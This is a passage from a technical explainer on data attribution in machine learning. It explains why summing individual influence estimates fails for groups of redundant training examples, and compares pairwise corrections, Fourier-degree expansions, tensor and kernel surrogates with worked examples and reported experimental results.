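where h is the share of the loss's curvature, in the direction that matters, that each copy supplies. If h = 0.05, the true effect is 1.05 times the forecast for one copy, twice the forecast for 10 copies and 20 times the forecast for 19. With fewer copies left, the model moves further for each one removed. Because the multiplier differs between groups, it can also spoil their ranking. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic cases with poor correlation and even forecasts of the wrong sign. They did not know why real datasets behaved so much better, or whether neural networks would too.

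*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes two ways that summing individual effects can fail to predict a group's effect in regression. In amplification, the group's effect is much larger than the sum, often because similar examples compensate for one another when only one is missing. In cancellation, removing additional examples undoes part of the effect. In either case, the two examples with the largest individual effects may not be the most influential pair.

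Summing the individual effects of near-duplicates can overestimate or underestimate their joint effect, depending on the starting point. If two examples are interchangeable and adding either to an empty training set raises the output by 1, the individual effects sum to 2, but adding both raises the output by only 1. Removing either one from a set that contains both changes nothing, so the individual effects sum to 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) criticises picking the highest-scoring examples because this ignores interactions and can over-count near-duplicates.

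### A correction for pairs

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of removed examples. The method estimates how far removing each example would shift the model's parameters, adds up the shifts, and then includes the curvature of the loss, which ordinary influence functions leave out.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and shifting it by x gives a test loss of ½(x + 0.2)². If each removal shifts the parameter by 0.1, the first-order estimate is that the loss rises by 0.02 per example, or 0.2 for ten. The actual rise for ten is 0.7. The extra 0.5 comes from the curvature, including 0.45 from pairs of different examples whose removals shift the parameter in the same direction. If five of the ten removals instead shifted it by −0.1, the shifts would cancel and the loss wouldn't change.

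To test the correction, Heo and colleagues retrained models without groups of similar examples. They used six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Each combination had 50 groups of 400 examples, or 100 examples for one small dataset. The groups within a combination were the same size, so differences in size could not inflate the correlations.

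The rank correlation between the ordinary sums and the retraining results ranged from strong to almost zero. The pairwise correction gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with gains of up to 0.67. With only 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the largest gains are clear but small differences between methods may be noise.

The correction still assumes that the parameter shifts themselves add up. Koh and colleagues often measured a prediction that is linear in the parameters. The new term is zero in that case, so it could not fix their underestimates. An older correction by Basu and colleagues does adjust the shifts, but it was unstable in these experiments, and combining it with the new term either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

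Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose data to add. They selected 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over seven tasks was 63.0 when they chose examples at random. It fell to 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influences, even though each of these looked useful by itself, and rose to 66.9 when they included the pairwise term.

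### Small random removals

*MAGIC*, which uses exact derivatives at the full dataset for one fixed seed, reports nearly perfect forecasts in a narrower setting. When the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the data, the rank correlation between the forecasts and the retraining results was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods scored about 0.25, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. The forecasts were also roughly the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on this method, notes that one such derivative gives forecasts for every possible removal.

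The forecasts became less accurate as the removals grew towards 20 per cent of the data, which *MAGIC* attributes to curvature in how the output depends on the example weights. Each test input needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The training process must also respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights. If it doesn't, one workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but the forecasts then ignore the influence of data used in those earlier steps.

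These results show that outputs can be close to linear around the full dataset, but random removals seldom test what happens when a whole group of redundant examples is removed. If a training set contains 20 near-duplicates, removing a random 1 per cent of the data deletes 0.2 of them on average, and the probability of deleting all 20 is about 10^−40. A method could score almost 1 on such removals and still predict no effect from deleting the whole cluster.

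### Checks before relying on a forecast

The runs used to fit a datamodel can also be used to check whether the effects of a proposed group's members are additive. If they are, a plot of average output against the number of members included is a straight line. If the members can replace one another, the plot rises steeply at first and then flattens. With 300,000 runs at p = 0.5 and a group of 20, about 60 runs include two or fewer members. If single-run outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the average over these runs has a standard error of about 0.13. Runs at p = 0.1 provide more data on removing the whole group, since 12 per cent of them include none of the 20, but their networks were trained on much less data overall.

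Comparing the group's total weight at two densities takes equally little computation. In the five-example case, the total weight of three examples is 1.13 at p = 0.5 and 0.15 at p = 0.9, so at least one of these totals must be a poor forecast of the effect of removing the three from the full dataset. Agreement between the totals is weaker evidence that they are good forecasts, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the totals.

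When the decision matters, it is worth retraining without the whole group and again without a random half of it. If the examples' effects are additive, the second change in the margin should be about half the first. At the speeds Ilyas and colleagues report, 20 runs on nearly all of CIFAR-10 take about 11 minutes on one GPU. The standard error for 20 runs, calculated earlier, is about 0.22, which is small enough to confirm a predicted fall of 2 in the margin but too large to confirm one of 0.1.

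Anyone validating a method for repeated use should include groups chosen by similarity or source in the tests. Searching only for large weights will miss a cluster of interchangeable images, because each image's weight is close to zero. It is best to compare forecast and actual effects separately for each group size, and to check the slope as well as the correlation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns that an additive total can hide structure within a group, so an accurate total doesn't show that the individual weights are right.

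The largest estimated weights tend to be too high by chance, so if they are used to choose which examples to remove, the effect of removing those examples should be estimated from a separate set of runs.

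## Adding pairwise and higher-degree terms

Interaction terms would let a datamodel represent redundancy, but there are usually far too many to estimate. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1,249,975,000 pairs, over 4,000 for each of the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random halves of the training set.

We can reduce the number of coefficients by dividing the training set into a few groups and including or excluding each group as a whole. With 24 groups, a formula with every term up to degree two has 301 coefficients: a constant, 24 single effects and 276 pairs. Including degree three brings the total to 2,325. The mathematics is the same, with z_i now standing for a group, but interactions inside a group become part of its single effect. To keep individual examples, we have to assume either that most interactions are zero or that a much smaller set of numbers determines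 them all.

### Two facts with three sources each

Suppose a question requires two facts, and each fact appears in three interchangeable groups. The output is 1 when the subset includes at least one group for each fact, and 0 otherwise:

f = [1 − (1−z1)(1−z2)(1−z3)]·[1 − (1−z4)(1−z5)(1−z6)].

At p = 0.5, 1 − z_i equals (1 − φ_i)/2, so the first bracket is

7/8 + (φ1 + φ2 + φ3)/8 − (φ1φ2 + φ1φ3 + φ2φ3)/8 + φ1φ2φ3/8.

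The first bracket's squared coefficients sum to 49/64 at degree zero, 3/64 at degree one, 3/64 at degree two and 1/64 at degree three. The second bracket has the same totals. The brackets share no groups, so when we multiply them, degrees add and squared coefficients multiply. In units of 1/4,096, f therefore has B_1 = 2·49·3 = 294, B_2 = 2·49·3 + 3·3 = 303 and B_3 = 2·49·1 + 2·3·3 = 116. Degrees four to six contribute another 22, so the variance is 735/4,096.

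The table shows how well the expansion does if we cut it off after each degree. The last two columns give its forecasts for removals from the full training set.

| Highest degree kept | Variance explained | Forecast fall, one group removed | Forecast fall, all three groups for one fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 81% | −0.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.19 | 0.88 |
| 6 (exact) | 100% | 0 | 1 |

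Adding pairwise terms improves the formula here. It doubles the explained variance and brings the forecast for the large removal close to the true value. The degree-three formula explains more of the variance than the degree-two formula but forecasts both removals slightly worse. This can happen because each formula is optimal for its degree on average over random subsets, and the full training set is only one of those subsets.

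The degree we need also depends on the density. At p = 0.9, nearly all failures happen because all three groups for one fact are missing. Degree-one terms then explain 3 per cent of the variance, terms up to degree two explain 27 per cent, and terms up to degree three explain almost all of it.

### Learning interactions from random subsets

The classical algorithm for learning a low-degree function from random evaluations, by Linial, Mansour and Nisan, estimates every Fourier coefficient up to degree d by averaging the output times φ_S. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) explains that the number of evaluations needed grows as N^d·log N, slightly faster than the number of coefficients. So many are needed because the small errors in the N^d estimates add up.

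Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, reduced this to log N for any fixed degree and accuracy. Their algorithm calculates the same averages but sets every small one to zero. For outputs between −1 and 1, p = 0.5 and degree at most d, it achieves a squared error below ε with probability 1 − δ from

exp(C·d^(3/2)·√(log d))/ε^(d+1) · log(N/δ)

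runs, where C is an unspecified constant.

The saving comes from the output being bounded. Suppose a linear function Σ c_i·φ_i stays between −1 and 1. On the subset where every term is positive, the function equals Σ|c_i|, so this sum is at most 1. At most 1/t coefficients can therefore exceed t in absolute value, and the squares of the rest add up to at most t, so dropping the rest loses little even if there are millions of them. For functions of degree d, the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality gives a similar bound, independent of N, on the sum of |f̂(S)|^(2d/(d+1)).

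The constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful in planning an experiment. For pairs among 50,000 examples, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit version of the theorem requires at least 160 million runs, and the old bound requires over a trillion.

*Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) proves that every algorithm needs on the order of 2^d·log N runs when N is large, even if it can choose its own subsets, so the growth with N can't be improved much. The paper also shows that the saving depends on tolerating some error. To learn the function exactly, an algorithm that chooses its subsets needs as many runs as there are coefficients, which is 301 for terms up to pairs among 24 groups.

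A second result in the same paper covers sparse functions. If m coefficients account for all but η of the squared length of f, and degrees above d account for at most t, then

(18m/ε)·log((2/δ)·(number of sets of up to d examples))

runs give an error of at most η + t + ε. The two-fact function has 64 nonzero coefficients. If its six groups are among 24, reducing the error to a tenth of the variance takes about a million runs by this bound, out of 17 million possible subsets. If the six are instead among 50,000 single examples, the bound rises only about fourfold.

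These theorems suit single-run correctness better than margins. Correctness lies between 0 and 1, so the argument holds despite seed noise, whereas margins are unbounded. The theorems also assume p = 0.5. Real outputs are only approximately of low degree, and for such functions the guarantee is much weaker. If the degrees above d have total weight t, the smallest error bound that Eskenazis and colleagues can guarantee is an unspecified constant times d²·log d/log(1/t). For d = 2 and t = 0.01, that is 0.6 times the constant.

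In a rough calculation for CIFAR-10, with 300,000 runs at p = 0.5 and single-run outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated change that one image makes to another's effect has a standard error of 0.0073. Across 1.25 billion pairs, the largest chance error is typically about 6.5 standard errors, so only interactions above 0.047 would stand out, compared with the earlier cut-off of 0.017 for single images. This is enough to detect very strong pairs, but not a cluster whose redundancy is spread over many weak pairs.

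### Degree and rank

A factorization machine assumes that the interactions follow a pattern, rather than that most of them are zero. It gives each example a short list of k numbers, and the weight of a pair is the inner product of the two lists. *Surrogate Modeling via Factorization Machine and Ising Model* (2025) notes that this keeps the number of weights from growing quadratically with the number of examples, N, and that computing a prediction takes time proportional to k·N. With k = 10, all the pairs of 50,000 images would need 500,000 numbers instead of 1.25 billion.

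The standard form handles redundancy poorly. The pairwise weights between near-duplicates should be negative, but in k dimensions at most k + 1 vectors can all have negative inner products with one another, so a cluster of 20 near-duplicates would need k of at least 19. Allowing each dimension to have its own sign removes this limit.

Heidari and colleagues apply the same idea to interactions of every degree. They write the output as a sum of R products, with one factor for each of N groups:

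f(z) = Σ_r (α_r1 + β_r1·z1)(α_r2 + β_r2·z2)…(α_rN + β_rN·zN).

The smallest R that works is the function's CP rank, named after a standard way of decomposing tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions). The formula has 2NR parameters. With N = 24 groups and R = 4, that is 192 parameters, fewer than the degree-two polynomial has.

Rank and degree measure different things. The product z1·z2·…·zN, which is 1 only when every group is present, has the highest possible degree, N, but its rank is one because it is a single product. A polynomial of degree three cannot represent it when N is above three. The sum z1 + z2 + … + zN has degree one but rank N, so a linear datamodel represents it easily, while this formula needs N products to represent it exactly. This matters less in practice because two products can approximate the sum as closely as we like, using [(1 + εz1)…(1 + εzN) − 1]/ε with a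 small enough ε.

The two-fact function has degree six and rank four. If a is the product of 1 − z_i over the first fact's three sources, and b is the same product for the second fact, then f = (1−a)(1−b) = 1 − a − b + ab, where each of the four terms is a single product. If each fact had ten sources, the degree would rise to 20 but the rank would still be four. The rank doubles with each additional fact that has several sources.

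A tensor train, their other model, handles this case better. It reads the groups in a fixed order and passes a list of r numbers from each group to the next. For functions like the two-fact one, r = 2 is enough for any number of facts if groups that teach the same fact are adjacent. If the order mixes the groups for two facts, r may need to be 4. The choice of order is therefore an extra assumption about the data.

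### The 24-group reasoning task

To test these models, Heidari and colleagues used their arithmetic task, in which a small transformer combines three additions. Each of the ten query types has its own sequence of additions. In the 24-group version, two of the three additions depend on which groups are chosen. For each of these two, three groups contain identical examples, as in the two-fact function. Examples of the third addition are in background data included in every run. The examples present the additions separately, so the queries test whether the network can combine them.

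The researchers included each of the 24 groups independently with probability 0.5, discarded duplicate subsets and trained a network from scratch on each remaining one. They used 256, 512 or 1,024 subsets to build the datamodels, setting aside a fifth of them only to choose settings such as the penalty or the rank. They then tested the datamodels on another 256 random subsets. All the datamodels also corrected for the number of groups in the subset, since a larger subset leaves less training time for each addition.

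The table shows the share of variance left unexplained on the test subsets, averaged over three training seeds. The last column shows the root-mean-square error, with 1,024 subsets, in predicting the effect of removing from the full set all three groups for one addition.

| Model | 256 subsets | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset size only | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.70 |
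| Linear | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.74 |
| Degree two | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.13 |
| Degree three | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 3.87 |
| Sparse degree three | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products (CP) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.40 |

With 512 subsets, both tensor models predicted better than any of the others did with 1,024.

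We can compare these errors with the two-fact calculation because the sampling density is the same and the output is nearly two-valued. In sets of three groups that Heidari and colleagues retrained separately, the log probability of the answer was almost 0 when both additions were covered and about −11.5 otherwise. In the calculation, stopping the expansion at degree one leaves 60 per cent of the variance unexplained. Estimating 25 coefficients by least squares from about 819 runs would raise this to 62 per cent, and the measured figure is 67. Stopping at degree two leaves 19 per cent, which estimation error raises to 30, and the measured figure is 35. The remaining differences could come from the size correction or from variation in the log probabilities within each of the two cases. The close match suggests that the task behaves much as designed.

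The expansion up to degree three leaves only 3 per cent unexplained, so a perfectly estimated cubic would beat the tensor train, which leaves 7 per cent. The fitted cubic did badly because it had 2,325 coefficients to estimate from far fewer runs. The tensor models therefore do better here mainly because they have fewer parameters to estimate, rather than because they include interactions of degree four and above.

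The sparse model should have been a good match, since only 42 coefficients up to degree three are nonzero for each query type. But the fitting procedure added terms one at a time from the raw products of the z_i, which are correlated. At p = 0.5, z1 and z1·z2 have a correlation of 0.58. Selecting from the standardised products φ_S would avoid this correlation, though I know of no comparison on the same runs.

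The joint-removal errors are harder to interpret because they appear to be averages over all ten query types, and only about one type fails in each removal. If so, a model that always predicted no change would have an error of about 3.6, and the two degree-three models did no better than that. Even the tensor train's error of 1.40 could mean that it mispredicted the failing query's fall of 11.5 by as much as 4.4. The linear model's joint-removal error rose from 2.56 with 256 subsets to 2.74 with 1,024, so more subsets did not always help.

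Removing a single group should have no effect in this task, because two other groups supply the same examples. The tensor train's forecasts were off by 0.56 on average, the linear model's by 1.18 and the cubic's by 1.33. This is the same order as in the two-fact table for linear and degree-two formulas, but the cubic did relatively worse, probably because of estimation error.

Heidari and colleagues tried two orderings of the groups for the tensor train, one based on which groups teach which addition and one random, and chose between them by validation error. This gave the tensor train an advantage over the sum of products, which doesn't depend on an ordering but did almost as well. A third tensor model, which arranges the groups in a tree, left 77 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a compact tensor formula does not guarantee a good fit.

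Better predictions did not always lead to better choices of data. When each model was used to choose the three groups it predicted would work best for each query type, the cubic and kernel models chose complete sets for all ten types after 1,024 subsets, and the tensor train did so for eight. In a 12-group version, each query needed three additions, and the task was to identify the sets of three groups that covered all three. The tensor train ranked these sets much better than the cubic model with 160 new subsets (average precision 0.76 against 0.32), but slightly worse with 64.

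### Kernel surrogates

The kernel model in the table predicts the output for a new subset by comparing it with every subset already tried. The similarity of two subsets is exp(−γ × the number of groups on which they differ), and the prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights to fit the recorded outputs, with a penalty that keeps the function smooth.

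Fourier analysis shows what this penalty does. At p = 0.5, the similarity of z and z′ is a constant times

Σ_S ρ^|S|·φ_S(z)·φ_S(z′), with ρ = (1 − e^(−γ))/(1 + e^(−γ)).

These are the same powers of ρ as in noise stability. The penalty on a squared coefficient of degree k is proportional to 1/ρ^k, so with γ = 0.2, each extra degree multiplies the penalty by ten. A kernel model therefore includes every interaction but favours low degrees. It treats all sets of the same size alike, so it cannot learn that interactions occur mainly within a few clusters.

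Zhang and colleagues proposed kernel surrogates for datamodels and found that they had lower residual errors than linear surrogates on all four of their tasks. The tasks have different types of output, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Examples in a prompt | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.2 | 0.1 |

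The rank correlations between predictions and outputs improved less than the error did. On modular addition, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the kernel. It rose by 0.08 on the quadratic arithmetic task, 0.11 on coin flips and 0.04 on robot manipulation. Much of the reduction in error may therefore come from changes in the size of the predictions rather than their order. The extra computation was negligible, because both kinds of surrogate used the same approximate outcomes and took one or two minutes.

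To choose prompt examples or training tasks, Zhang and colleagues scored each item by the kernel's average prediction over random subsets that include it. For coin flips, the examples chosen this way gave a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for those chosen with the linear surrogate. This score equals the mean prediction plus (1−p) times the item's average influence, so it ranks items exactly as the weights of a linear datamodel fitted to the kernel would. The kernel may have estimated those averages better, but the selection did not use interactions directly, which would require scoring whole sets.

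*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to parts of an example. A stretch of road might have a satellite image and a table of traffic data, and the surrogate predicts the test loss when either or both are missing. An example counts as present if at least one part remains, the same rule as for an interchangeable pair. The kernel multiplies two similarities. The first depends on how many examples are present in one selection but not the other, and the second compares the parts of examples present in both. This avoids counting a missing example again for each of its parts.

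On accident prediction in six US states, linear surrogates had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.58 with measured losses, and the structured kernel had 0.57 to 0.70. The structured kernel also scored higher on all six tasks from a standard multimodal benchmark. Most of the gain seems to come from allowing interactions at all, since in Delaware, Massachusetts and Maryland its average score was about a third higher than the linear surrogate's but only 9.6 per cent higher than an ordinary kernel's.

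They also prove a bound on the prediction error that does not explicitly include the number of examples. The required number of runs is roughly the squared norm of the loss function, using the norm from the kernel penalty, divided by the allowed error. The number of examples can still affect the bound through that norm. For an ordinary kernel with γ = 1/N, ρ is about 1/(2N), so a term of degree k has a squared norm proportional to (2N)^k. A bound of this form then requires on the order of N^k runs, about as many as there are coefficients.

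### Smaller gains outside constructed tasks

The improvements were less consistent on tasks that Heidari and colleagues had not designed around strong interactions. In the factual-association experiment mentioned earlier, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on 88 combinations of ten groups of documents about sports and music. A single sum of products raised the explained share of the variance from 58 to 67 per cent, but a degree-two model did not raise it. Averaging several tensor fits raised it to 73 per cent. But when they fitted eight versions from different starting points and kept the best on validation data, it was only 62 per cent, so some of the gain depends on the fit. The 15 test splits all reused the same 88 outcomes.

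They fine-tuned a news classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, on all 256 combinations of eight groups, with six adapter sizes and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. This gave exact Banzhaf values to compare with the estimates. When fit to 128 of the combinations, the tensor train had a median relative error of 0.163, compared with 0.170 for the linear model and 0.201 for the degree-two model. But over all the budgets they tried, polynomial and kernel models did better than the tensor models at every adapter size.

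Each language model prompt contained four examples chosen from 500 candidates. The best interaction models reduced the prediction error by about 10 per cent on coin flips and 7 per cent on mathematical word problems. Doing much better would be hard because the data provide no direct evidence about most pairs of examples. The 800 prompts used for fitting contain at most 4,800 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

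Interactions can also be strong in ordinary classifiers. One example is a simple word-count classifier of news articles with ten training groups. When the models were fitted to 256 subsets, the linear datamodel left 49 per cent of the variance unexplained, a polynomial of degree two or three left 5 per cent, and the tensor train left 3 per cent. Each news category is split into two or three groups, and the classifier probably fails on a category only when all of its groups are missing, much as in the two-fact example.

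The amount of interaction also depends on how long training lasts. In an arithmetic task with eight groups, interactions accounted for up to 66 per cent of the variance during training but 22 per cent at the end. Two halves of the same material reinforced each other around the time the network learned the task but were redundant by the end. A datamodel fitted to networks whose training stopped early could therefore have the wrong sign for a pair's interaction.

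### When extra terms are worth the runs

Adding terms reduces the residual but leaves more coefficients to estimate. For the two-fact function among 24 groups, the formula for least squares gives linear and degree-two models the same expected error at about 430 runs, and the degree-two model has lower expected error with more runs than that. If seed noise has as much variance as f, the crossover is at about 1,100 runs. If, in addition, the linear datamodel explains 90 per cent of f and pairs explain the rest, it is at about 3,100. A ridge penalty lowers these numbers but does not change their order.

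Comparing outputs on overlapping subsets can show how large the residual is before any pairwise terms are fitted. If interactions account for 5 per cent of the variance on random subsets, adding terms can explain at most another 5 per cent of it. If the recorded output is a probability, the log-odds are also worth trying before adding these terms.

Whether to fit a surrogate depends as much on how many removals it will be used to predict as on how many terms it has. For a single removal, retraining 20 times without the group is simpler and more reliable than using 1,000 runs to fit a surrogate. But testing all 276 pairs of 24 groups directly, with 20 runs each, would take 5,520 runs. With eight groups there are only 256 subsets, so it may be best to train on all of them and skip the surrogate. For individual examples in a large dataset, gradient methods such as the pairwise correction of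 Heo and colleagues are usually more practical than fitting pairs.

If a surrogate seems worthwhile, a kernel is a reasonable first choice because it is easy to fit and improved on the linear model in most of these comparisons. Tensor models are more attractive when the training data has known sources that can replace or complete one another. Validating either kind only on random subsets can be misleading. In the 24-group task, the sparse cubic model easily beat the linear model on random subsets but had more than twice the linear model's error on joint removals.
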